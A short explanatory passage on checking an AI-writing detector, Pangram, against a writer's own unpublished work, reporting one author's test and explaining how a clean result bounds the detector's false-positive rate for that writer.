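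Whitcomb also tested about 80,000 words of his own writing, including two unpublished novels that he wrote years before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of it. The developers can't have trained on the novels, which avoids the main problem with public texts. As he acknowledges, the test covers only one person's style, so it provides little evidence of how Pangram classifies other people's writing.

A writer accused of using AI needs a test of the detector on their own writing. If the detector flags none of 60 passages from the writer's earlier unpublished work, its false-positive rate for that writer is probably below 5%, provided the passages are reasonably independent and similar in genre and length to the disputed text. If it flags several, its flag on the disputed text is weak evidence.
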